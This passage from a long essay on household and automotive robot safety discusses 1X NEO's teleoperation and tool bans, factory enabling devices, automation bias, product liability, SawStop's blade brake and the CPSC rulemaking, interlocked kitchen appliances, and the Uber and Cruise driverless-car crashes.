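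The same post describes a prototype cooking a steak for a video. A person controlled all its movements through a virtual-reality headset while the robot seasoned the meat, turned it and took it out of the pan. The robot needed help to switch on the burner, and it knocked over the olive oil. Its hands can evidently do some cooking under human control, so the ban on hot things looks like the company's choice. The ban on heavy things probably has more to do with the hardware, since each arm can carry only 18 pounds.

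Public statements don't make clear whether the bans also apply to remote operators. Børnich's remark, as Road to VR reports it, doesn't distinguish between the robot acting alone and a person steering it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal review that mentions "controls over when and what the operator can do", which may or may not include a ban on knives. If operators may pick up a knife, booking an operator is already a way to unlock cutting.

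Such a ban is also hard to enforce. A temperature probe can detect a hot pan, but no simple sensor in a gripper measures sharpness, so a trained model would presumably have to recognise the knife. If it mistook a paring knife for a spoon, the ban would have no effect. A human operator is much less likely to make that mistake.

Customers have not yet tested any of this. 1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production and that the first robots would go to its laboratory and to internal home testing. The company planned to start shipping to customers in 2026, but no reliable report of a shipment seems to have appeared by early October.

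### How an owner admits an operator

1X's *NEO* product page describes a robot that works autonomously by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner schedules a session with a "1X Expert", who guides the robot remotely. The experts are 1X employees based in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Neo Wants to Usher in the Era of ‘Robotics Slop’*. At the scheduled time, the owner still has to let the operator in with a spoken command or on a phone, SMARTmania reports. The robot's ear rings then light up blue, and the owner can end the session at any time, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

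The operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and owners can mark rooms that the robot must not enter. These are sensible privacy protections, but they can reduce safety. Blurring may hide what a child is reaching for, and if the hall is off limits, the operator can't send the robot there to check who is about to come through the door.

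Operators also get little sense of touch through the robot. In the Wall Street Journal's demonstration, a person controlled everything NEO did, but the robot still took two minutes to fold one garment and almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. Road to VR attributes some of the awkwardness to consumer headsets and controllers, which leave the operator relying on sight, probably with some delay. An operator cutting carrots this way might not feel whether the knife is touching a carrot or a finger.

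An owner who admits an operator therefore decides who controls the robot and when, but doesn't establish that the room is safe for a knife. According to the product page, owners can also schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, so the person who gave permission may be miles away when the work starts. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere in the world, using the app and a headset.

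### Keys and enabling devices in factories

People sometimes have to work inside the fence of an industrial robot, for instance to teach the arm a new path. Opening the gate normally stops the robot. To move the arm with the gate open, a trained worker has to do three things:

1. The worker selects manual mode with a key or an access code, which locks out the automatic program and brings in reduced speed.
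2. The worker holds an enabling device, a switch with three positions, in its middle position. This permits motion but doesn't start it.
3. The worker presses a separate hold-to-run button to move the arm. The arm stops when the worker lets go.

The enabling device is a three-position switch. A light squeeze moves it to the middle position and closes the circuit, while releasing it or squeezing harder opens the circuit. Both have to stop the robot because a frightened person may do either. Somebody who faints or jumps back lets go. Somebody who is pinned against a wall by the arm or gets an electric shock may clench the hand, and an ordinary two-position switch would then keep the robot moving. When the clenched hand relaxes, the switch passes through the middle position again, but the contacts stay open until the worker releases it fully and presses it again.

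Some robots also have a manual mode for speeds above 250 mm/s, which workers use to check a finished program. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required the worker to select this mode deliberately and confirm the choice. The speed had to start at no more than 250 mm/s. The worker then raised it in steps from the handheld control, which displayed the chosen speed, and had to hold both the enabling device and the hold-to-run button while doing so.

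If two people are working inside the fence with enabling devices, the arm moves only while both hold theirs in the middle position. Either person can stop it alone. The fence keeps others out, so everyone exposed to the robot can stop it.

### An unlock for cutting vegetables

Suppose the manufacturer of the household robot copies this arrangement so that the robot can cut carrots. The unlock briefly replaces the certified set C from the previous section with a larger one. The learned layer can still narrow the larger set but can't unlock it. The figures below are invented, except for the 250 mm/s.

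| Question | Answer for cutting carrots |
|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | An adult in the kitchen who has the key and has practised with the device |
| What must this person see? | The chopping board and the floor for about 3 m around it |
| Which limit changes? | The pressure limit, and only for the blade |
| Which limits stay? | 250 mm/s for the arm, the force cap, and all contact limits for the rest of the body |
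| Where does it apply? | In a box 40 cm wide, 30 cm deep and 15 cm high above the board |
| For how long? | While the person holds the enabling device, and for at most five minutes |
| What ends it? | Releasing or clenching the device, a lost signal, the blade leaving the box, or the timer |

Simple sensors can enforce most of these terms. If the robot has locked its wheels and grips the knife in a socket that fits only one way, the joint encoders give the blade's position. The speed cap needs separate enforcement because a robot's hardware may be able to move much faster. According to 1X, NEO's hands have a top speed of 8 m/s, 32 times the cap.

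The 3 m in the table is based on how long a person takes to stop the arm. Suppose the holder needs 0.7 seconds to notice a child and let go. Using the same controller delay and braking as in the section on faster motion, the controller then reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm stops from 250 mm/s in another 0.075 seconds. A child running at 3 m/s covers 2.6 m in those 0.875 seconds. For a remote operator, delays in the picture and the stop command add a total of 0.3 seconds, which increases the distance to 3.5 m.

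The holder's own hands need protection too. With a one-handed device, the other hand is free to catch a carrot that rolls off the board, and many people would do that without thinking. The device could require both hands, or it could hang from a fixed point too far from the board for its holder to reach the blade.

Someone who can stand in the kitchen for five minutes could usually have cut the carrots themselves, so this unlock mainly helps people who can't safely use a knife, such as the eighty-year-old with unsteady hands in the first section. But arthritis or a tremor can also make it hard to hold a switch in its middle position. Three-position foot switches exist, but they have to suit a person who may also be unsteady on their feet.

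Letting a remote operator unlock the task would save more labour, and it would be quite safe if the house were certainly empty. But it is again hard to know that the house is empty. An owner who says "I'm at work" confirms only that one person is out, and a cleaner or a teenager with a key may still walk in.

### Accepting a risk is not detecting a hazard

An owner who turns the key may be consenting to the risk of having a robot with a knife nearby, or claiming that nobody's hand is within reach of the blade. The consent can be valid even if the claim is false.

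Adults accept risks for themselves all the time, such as when they use kitchen knives. An owner who lives alone and understands how the robot fails could reasonably decide that fresh vegetables are worth a small chance of a cut. The owner can't make this decision for a friend's four-year-old, who is too young to meaningfully agree to the risk. A parent can decide for their own child up to a point, but only if they know about the risk. A remote operator has no standing to accept a risk for anyone in the house.

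The factory rule does not carry over easily because it gives every exposed person a switch, and a toddler can't use one. Anyone without a switch would have to stay behind a door with a certified sensor that stops the robot when the door opens or, if the robot's base is locked, beyond the reach of its arm. The unlock would then cover only people who hold a switch, as it does in a factory.

Without such a barrier, the holder has to detect the child, and so does the remote operator if there is one. The cameras in the robot's head are poorly placed for this. Suppose they are 1.6 m above the floor and the robot is working at a kitchen island 0.9 m high, whose far edge is 0.7 m away. The lowest line of sight over that edge drops one metre for every metre it travels horizontally. A crawling child 40 cm tall would be out of view anywhere within half a metre of the island's far side, and the operator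 might not see the child until a hand came over the edge.

A person standing in the room can notice more, because they can hear footsteps and lean over to look. But an enabling device's rating, like that of the certified wireless link in the section on faster motion, covers only how reliably it delivers the stop, not how reliably the person holding it notices a child.

### Automation bias and habituation

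A robot that displayed its own judgment of the room could make the person unlocking the task less watchful. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students did a simulated flight task in which they had to watch gauges and respond to events. Some also had a very reliable computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students with only the gauges. When it recommended something that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

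Those results came from students with an unfamiliar task and nothing at stake, so the numbers won't apply directly to a parent watching a kitchen. They suggest how much less effective a human check can become when it stops being independent. Suppose the robot's person detector misses 1% of approaches. If the holder independently misses 3%, both miss about 3 approaches in 10,000. If the holder relies on the detector and misses 41% of the approaches the detector misses, both miss about 41 in 10,000, about 14 times as many.

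A manufacturer might respond by removing the green "all clear" light and showing only warnings. That would help prevent the second kind of error, where people follow a wrong recommendation, but would do little about the first, because the students who missed events were reacting to the absence of a warning. Asking the holder to confirm where each household member is might work better, since it makes them look before they consult the robot.

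If an owner unlocks cutting every evening and a child is within reach on one evening in 1,000, the confirmation question will matter once every three years or slightly more often, on average, and the owner will probably have stopped reading it by then. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling with further ones. It fell considerably less when the warnings changed their appearance.

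People click through some warnings more often than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown in ordinary use. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, compared with 33% for Firefox users. In both browsers, the rate for malware and phishing warnings was below 25%. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, which may partly explain why people click through them more often than malware and phishing warnings. The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters too.

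This is a reason for a robot to ask rarely. The owner is more likely to notice a prompt that appears only before the robot picks up a blade than one that also appears before it vacuums the stairs. Even so, if owners respond as people do to the more effective browser warnings, one in four or five might click through it without much thought.

### A voice, a phone or a switch

The way a person gives permission also affects what the robot can infer from it.

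| | Spoken request | Confirmation in an app | Held enabling device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission? | Somebody whose voice reached the microphone | Somebody with the unlocked phone | Somebody with the device |
| Is this person in the kitchen? | Probably | Possibly not | Yes, if the device works only there |
| How long does it count? | Until a timer or another command ends it | Until a timer or another command ends it | Only while the person holds it |
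| What if the person faints or walks away? | The robot carries on | The robot carries on | The robot stops |

Speech is the weakest evidence of the three. In January 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated a girl's order for a dollhouse on air, and viewers complained that the Alexa speakers in their homes had tried to place the same order. A robot could learn to recognise its owner's voice, but that adds another trained model whose mistakes would loosen a limit. Speech works well for stopping the robot, because a frightened child can shout "stop" and a false "stop" does little harm.

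An app is better at establishing who gave permission, especially if it requires a fingerprint, and it leaves a record. But approval through an app doesn't show that the room is safe. The owner can approve a task in the kitchen from a train, hours after last seeing the room, and the permission stays in force even if conditions there change. 1X uses app approval to decide whether a stranger may look through the robot's cameras, which suits it better because that decision doesn't depend on where a child is standing.

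Of the three, only the held device continuously checks that a person is present. It can't tell an adult from a ten-year-old, which is why factories combine it with a key. A home robot could require all three, using the app to identify the adult, the key to release the knife and the held device to keep the arm moving. Someone who just wants a carrot cut may well find this excessive, and owners tend to tape down a switch when they think it's unnecessary. Taping is harder, though still possible, when the switch works only in its middle position.

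### Who is liable for an authorised injury

Suppose an owner unlocks the robot's use of a knife, and a visiting child reaches over the cutting board and loses the tip of a finger. The manufacturer could show a record of the owner's confirmation and argue that the robot did exactly what the owner had authorised.

1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) cap the company's total liability at the $200 deposit, even for negligence, as far as the law permits. Under the terms, specifications on the website are general illustrations and not a warranty. These terms govern the pre-order, and buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale before they get a robot, so the cap for an injury at home could differ.

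A contract with the owner gives the manufacturer little protection against a claim by an injured child. The contract is governed by California law, and the state's courts have held manufacturers strictly liable for defective products since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963. In that case, a man was struck on the head by a piece of wood that flew out of a home power tool his wife had given him. The court ruled that the manufacturer could not use warranty terms to define the scope of its own responsibility. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the same court extended strict liability to bystanders.

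The child's lawyers would still have to show a defect. They might argue that a guard or a door sensor would have prevented the injury at reasonable cost, or that the manufacturer should have expected owners to confirm without looking. The owner's consent would matter mainly as evidence about the owner's conduct. A court could find the owner negligent for unlocking a knife with a child in the house, and divide responsibility between the owner and the manufacturer.

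A remote operator adds a third person. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so if a 1X employee were controlling the robot while it held the knife, the child's family could make a claim against 1X without proving that the robot was defective. That may be a good reason for 1X not to let its operators handle knives through the robot, whatever its engineers think about the risk.

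The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. SMARTmania expects NEO to reach other countries in 2027 at the earliest, so any robots that 1X sells in the EU would fall under these rules.

Holding the switch could weaken the owner's legal position, because it places them at the scene with the means to stop the arm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a machine they only partly controlled. An owner with 0.7 seconds to notice a crawling child behind a kitchen island would fit that description, particularly if the robot's display had shown no warning.

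## Safer tools and kitchens instead of looser limits

An owner has to watch the robot's knife only because the blade is bare. ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, puts protective measures in order:

1. Designers first try to remove the hazard, for example by choosing a process that needs no blade.
2. If they can't, they put a guard or a protective device between the hazard and people.
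3. They warn users about the risk that is left, through labels, signals and instructions.

Buying the loaf of bread already sliced could remove the hazard. A guard could be a slicer that runs only with its lid shut, and a warning could be an announcement from the robot that it is about to use a knife. Relaxing a safety limit is not a step in this order, because it weakens a safeguard instead of adding one. A manufacturer that follows the standard would look for a different tool before asking whether a model's scene understanding is good enough to justify a looser limit.

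Warnings come last because they have to persuade people to change their behaviour, and they depend on people behaving the same way when tired or under stress. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gives this reason in its proposed rule for table saws, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

### How a table saw detects a finger

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. Since 2004, the American company SawStop has sold table saws that put a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood hardly affects the signal, but touching the blade changes it immediately because the human body conducts electricity. The change releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade usually stops within 5 milliseconds, and its momentum pulls it below the table.

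To test the system, CPSC engineers pushed a conductive probe into the spinning blade at 1 m/s. In 11 runs the cuts were 1.5 to 2.8 mm deep, within the 3.5 mm that the proposed rule would have allowed. Cuts up to 4 mm deep in a finger generally heal without complications, and the engineers subtracted 0.5 mm because the probe has no outer layer of skin. Depth increased linearly with the speed of approach. Hands seem to approach at no more than about 0.37 m/s, according to Stephen Gass, one of SawStop's founders, so most real cuts should be shallower than those in the test.

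The saw measures one electrical property of whatever touches the blade, so it doesn't have to recognise a hand or predict where it will go. A certified layer can make this kind of simple check. But the blade stays bare and the user still gets a small cut, so the system is a safeguard and does not remove the hazard.

A robot's kitchen knife could carry a similar signal, but vegetables are mostly water, which could cause false stops. Wet or freshly cut wood can trigger the saw's brake by mistake, according to ENR's *Trump administration drops planned consumer table saw safety rule*, and a carrot on a wet steel counter might trigger the knife's stop in the same way. The robot would also have to stop its whole arm very quickly. With its collision detection on, the arm that Haddadin and colleagues tested could push a knife up to 9 mm into silicone, more than twice the depth in the proposed rule.

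### What injuries and false trips cost

American emergency departments treated an estimated 26,500 blade-contact injuries from table saws in 2017, including 2,800 amputations. Including injuries treated in clinics and other settings, the total was about 49,000. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) put their cost at $3.97 billion, or about $80,650 per injury. Pain and suffering, which the agency estimates from jury awards, account for 69% of that cost.

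SawStop's data on more than 7,000 activations include no severe injuries. CPSC more cautiously assumed a 90% reduction in injury costs, because some people touch a blade while the motor or the safety system is off. It calculated that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 to $2.32 billion a year. However, the final calculation appears to count all injury costs as savings instead of 90%. Correcting this gives about $1.1 to $2.1 billion.

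Each activation ruins the brake cartridge and usually the blade. SawStop says it replaces the cartridge for free if the stored data confirm contact with skin, so the owner pays for false trips. The company estimates that the brake fires about once in nine years of use, counting both real contacts and false trips. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, claims it fires more than once a year, at $155 to $210 each time. But in an earlier comment to CPSC, the institute estimated that replacement parts cost about $36 a year, which at those prices means one activation every four to six years.

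Even a high rate of false trips would not settle the matter. The table shows the case of one activation a year for a small bench saw, using CPSC's figures of a ten-year lifespan and a 3% discount rate.

| Item, over ten years | Amount per saw |
|---|---|
| Cartridges and blades, at one activation a year | $1,320 to $1,790 |
| Extra manufacturing cost, and the loss to buyers who can no longer afford a saw | $220 to $1,110 |
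| Total cost | $1,540 to $2,900 |
| Injury costs avoided, at 90% effectiveness | $3,150 |

The saw still pays for itself on these figures. But the Power Tool Institute cites a review that found the cost of injuries to be at least 50% lower. Halving the last line gives about $1,580, so the saw would break even only at the lowest cost estimate. The result therefore depends more on the value placed on avoiding a hand injury than on the number of false trips.

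False trips can still lead people to switch the protection off. The saw has a bypass mode for cutting wet wood and metal, and this mode ends when the user restarts the saw. ENR points out that homebuilders who cut damp framing lumber could have many false trips, and those who use the bypass to avoid them work without protection.

The Power Tool Institute also claims that SawStop users are nearly five times as likely to touch the blade, because they feel safe enough to leave off the guard. Some of that difference may come from reporting, since SawStop owners can get a free cartridge for reporting even a scratch. Even if the claim is true, five times as many contacts, each doing a tenth of the harm, would halve the total cost of injuries.

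### How the US rulemaking ended

Gass and his colleagues petitioned CPSC for a rule in April 2003. The agency began the formal process in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and issued a revised version in 2023. On 20 August 2025 it announced that it was dropping the rule, and it completed the withdrawal on 29 September. Any future rule would have to start with a new proposal, according to the Federal Register notice (2025).

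The announcement, CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), covers several rules together. Its objections are unnecessary costs, less consumer choice and less competition, but it contains no new test results or injury data for saws. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reports that consumer advocates expected more amputations.

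The objections about cost and competition had some basis. CPSC estimated in 2023 that the rule would more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to at least $400, and reduce sales by 17% to 50%. SawStop held most of the relevant patents and had already used two of them to get a rival Bosch saw barred from the United States. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, CPSC commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) objected that the company had offered to give up only one of more than 100 patents, and only once the rule was in force. SawStop had also just sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer whose system CPSC staff had named as a possible competitor.

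Felder's saw uses an electric field to detect a hand before it touches the blade, then drops the blade below the table undamaged. The user resets the saw with a button, according to Woodshop News' *Felder Brings K 700 PCS Sliding Table Saw to U.S. Market*, so a false trip costs almost nothing. The saw starts at $14,998.

A robot manufacturer has an easier task than CPSC because it can choose which tools its own robot uses, instead of having to change every saw or knife on the market.

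### Interlocked appliances and enclosed kitchens

Guards protect people only while they are in place. In 299 table saw accidents that the trade group analysed for CPSC, 35% of the saws came with a modern modular guard, and more than half of those saws' users had removed it. An industry standard has required such guards on new saws since 2010, but emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade-contact injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no significant trend. The manufacturers cite CPSC's own 2017 study, in which saws with the new guards had about a seventh of the risk of older ones. CPSC replies that the study covered only one year, and that more careful people may have bought the newer saws.

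An interlock is a switch that keeps a machine from running while its guard is open or missing. Without one, workers can be seriously injured. Occupational Health & Safety's *Company Fined After Poorly Guarded Planer Partially Severs Worker's Fingers* (2026) describes a British case in which a wood planer had no interlocked guards on its access doors, leaving the moving blades within a worker's reach.

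Many kitchens already have a food processor, which is an interlocked machine. The table compares it with three other ways of changing the tool or the room.

| Equipment | Hazard that disappears | Hazard that remains | Does the robot need a looser limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocked food processor | A moving blade within reach | The bare disc during cleaning | No |
| Temperature-limited hob | Oil that heats until it catches fire | Burns and spills | No |
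| Enclosed cutting station | A moving blade within reach | Jams, crumbs and blade changes | No |
| Enclosed robotic kitchen | Contact with the arm, knife or pan during cooking | Loading, cleaning and hot food | Yes, but only inside, and a door switch can permit it |

A food processor's motor runs only when the bowl and lid are locked together. The robot drops carrots into a feed tube and presses them down with a blunt plastic pusher, which takes little force. A child who reaches over at that moment touches only plastic. The tube has to be long and narrow enough to keep out a small child's hand as well as an adult's.

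The disc also has to stop before anyone can reach it. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 20 cm in an eighth of a second, so a disc that keeps spinning for a second after the lid opens can still cut someone. To prevent this, the lid can stay locked until the disc has stopped.

A temperature-limited hob measures the pan's temperature and cuts the heat when it gets too high. A limit of 230 °C keeps common cooking oils well below the temperature at which they ignite, so the oil would not overheat if the arm froze with the pan on the hob. But a pan at 230 °C burns skin on contact, so the robot still needs its rules about tilting, braking and backing away. The robot could also no longer cook some dishes that need very high heat.

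An enclosed cutting station works like a food processor for larger items such as bread. The robot puts the loaf in a box, closes the door and presses a button, and a motor inside moves the blade. Crumbs and crusts will sometimes jam the blade. Several of the palletizer accidents in the section on factories began with a worker clearing a blockage, so opening the door has to cut the power to the blade. Closing the door must not restart the machine.

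An enclosed robotic kitchen is a small version of a factory cell, with an arm, a hob and knives behind glass. Inside it, the arm may use a bare knife at full speed, which no contact limit would allow in an open room. A switch allows this only when the door is closed, so the robot doesn't need a model to detect whether anyone is near. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a hand can travel 64 cm in that time, so the door should also stay locked until everything inside has stopped moving. A door switch can't detect a toddler who climbed in before the door closed, so the manufacturer would have to make the space too small or too high for a toddler to enter, or add a certified sensor inside.

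### A lighter, softer arm

A manufacturer can also make the robot itself less dangerous. If a moving arm strikes somebody who is free to move away, and both behave roughly like masses with a spring between them, the peak force is

F = v·√(μk), with μ = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂),

where v is the arm's speed, k is the stiffness of the contact, and m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the moving part of the arm and the struck part of the body. Suppose the arm hits a chest with an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m.

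| Arm | Peak force at 1 m/s | Speed at which the peak force is 99 N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg, no padding | 333 N | 0.30 m/s |
| 2.5 kg, no padding | 243 N | 0.41 m/s |
| 2.5 kg, with padding of 5,000 N/m | 99 N | 1.00 m/s |

The light, padded arm can move more than three times as fast as the heavy one for the same peak force. The padding has to compress by about 2 cm, so it must be thicker than that. Engineers could use measurements like these to justify a higher certified speed limit for the padded arm, whether or not anyone is in the room. The kitchen robot might then cross the floor faster without relying on a person detector.

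Drives that yield when pushed help in a similar way. A gearbox that slows a motor by a factor of 100 multiplies the rotor's effective inertia by 100². A rotor of 5 × 10⁻⁵ kg·m² then acts like one of 0.5 kg·m², which is equivalent to adding 2 kg half a metre along the arm. With a gear ratio of 10, it adds only 20 grams. A spring between the motor and the arm also separates the two during a quick impact.

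None of these features makes a knife less sharp. The padding covers the arm but not the cutting edge, and a lighter arm still has to press hard enough to cut. A spring in the drive would soften a sudden blow, but it transmits the full force once the robot presses steadily, so a soft robot protects a trapped hand less well than a bumped one.

### Slicing vegetables with a knife or a slicer

A safer robot and a safer tool differ most clearly in how many judgments a learned layer has to get right. Suppose the robot slices vegetables once a day, with either a held knife or an interlocked slicer, and washes up afterwards.

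| Stage | What the model must get right with a knife | What it must get right with a slicer |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the tool | This object is sharp | Nothing |
| Starting | No hand is within reach of the blade | Nothing, because the motor can't start with the lid open |
| Each stroke | The blade is above a vegetable and not a finger | Nothing, because the tube keeps fingers out |
| During the whole cut | Nobody is about to reach in | Nothing, for the same reason |
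| Washing up | Nobody is close to the blade | Nobody is close to the disc |

If each of the five judgments needed with the knife is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, at least one is wrong in about 1 job in 200, or nearly twice a year. With the slicer, the one remaining judgment is wrong about once in three years. Most of these errors would hurt nobody. But the estimate understates how often the robot would err with the knife, because it counts the judgment about each stroke only once per job, and the robot makes that judgment at every stroke.

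The slicer's safety depends instead on its interlock. If the interlock met PL d and the slicer ran for five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year, the interlock would fail dangerously at most about once in 33,000 years of use. An ordinary household appliance may well fall short of PL d, but a robot manufacturer could test the interlock or build a better one.

Even with the slicer, the robot has to make a judgment when washing up, because a bare disc in a moving gripper is much like a held knife. Blades also injure people when they aren't running. In a survey of stationary saw injuries from 2007 and 2008 that CPSC cites, the motor was off in 5.5% of cases. If the slicer kept its disc inside a plastic cassette that the robot put in the dishwasher whole, the robot would no longer need to make this last judgment. A person could replace the worn disc once a year.

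### The limits of a safer kitchen

The cost of safer equipment varies widely. An interlocked food processor is cheap compared with a humanoid robot, but an enclosed kitchen with its own arm requires buying a second robot and rebuilding part of the room, which renters often can't do. It is also unclear who would pay. A manufacturer that includes a slicer with its robot raises its price, while a competitor may let its robot use the owner's knives.

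A more serious objection is that special tools take away a humanoid's main advantage. Companies give these robots hands so they can use the things people already own. A slicer can't carve a roast chicken, open a parcel or cut a birthday cake, and a separate machine for each job would fill the counters. If most of the work happens inside machines, a simple arm that loads them may be a better product than a humanoid.

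However, the robot doesn't have to do every job at first. 1X has already given up some generality by initially blocking cooking on NEO. If slicers and food processors handle most daily cutting, a person can do the rest, such as carving a chicken. Those few jobs would then be the only reason to let a model lift the limit on a bare blade.

Homes will still be full of ordinary knives, though, even if people buy slicers. A robot that clears a table has to deal with a steak knife under a napkin. The manufacturer could fit approved tools with electronic tags and let the robot grip long, thin objects firmly only if they carry one. The robot would then refuse to do so without a tag, much as FreeMove treats unexplained space as occupied. It would leave some untagged spoons on the table, and it would need a model to decide which objects are long and thin. It could still knock an unseen knife off the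 counter or sweep it up with the napkin.

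## Automated driving, where safety rests on learned perception

To be useful, a driverless taxi has to travel fast enough to kill people, whereas a kitchen robot can often work slowly or use a slicer instead of a knife. The taxi can avoid people only if it detects them in time, and it relies largely on trained models to do so. Driving is therefore the strongest precedent for trusting learned perception with people's lives. Uber and Cruise each lost much of that trust in a single crash, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

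### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar first detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away. Most of the labels the system later gave her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

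| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
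| 2.5 s | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate a direction of travel, so it predicted the object's path from what objects with the new label usually do. For vehicles and bicycles, that meant travelling along their lane. An object labelled "other" had no usual behaviour, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. As a result, the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not detect that she was crossing.

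The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

A tracker without labels would probably have done better, since a few successive positions are enough to show that something is moving into the car's lane. FreeMove, the factory system, counts unexplained space as occupied, which is the opposite of Uber's default. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

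### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator during that second. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason.

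When the second was over, the software would brake only if it could still avoid the crash within those two limits. Since it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows what earlier braking might have achieved. The recorded speeds put the car about 22.3 m from the woman when the emergency began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to

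√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s,

or 17 mph. But under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would have helped very little.

Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

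### The brake that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brake controller could not prioritize between two sets of commands.

Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

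These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed perfect sensors. It also rated the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that until about a second before the crash. Even so, the NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

Volvo's system also has to recognise pedestrians, so it is less simple than a light curtain. But it has tighten-only authority because it can only add braking, and its misses would not have made Uber's system less safe. After the crash, Uber solved both technical problems by changing its radar frequencies and agreeing with Volvo on when each system takes priority.

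With the car's factory automatic braking off, the operator was the last protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's cars had already driven that 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or more than half a million miles, but that experience had not led the company to fix how its software handled someone crossing mid-block.

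### Cruise's car moved again after stopping

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then classified the accident as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging her 20 feet (6 m) underneath it (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

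Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. The taxi had accurately tracked both the woman and the other car up to the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the taxi then failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

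Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. The software therefore had to choose between pulling over and staying put. As argued in the section on semantic filters, a model should make such a choice only if either option would be tolerable as a mistake. Staying put after a side impact delays traffic, but pulling over with a person under the car is not a tolerable mistake.

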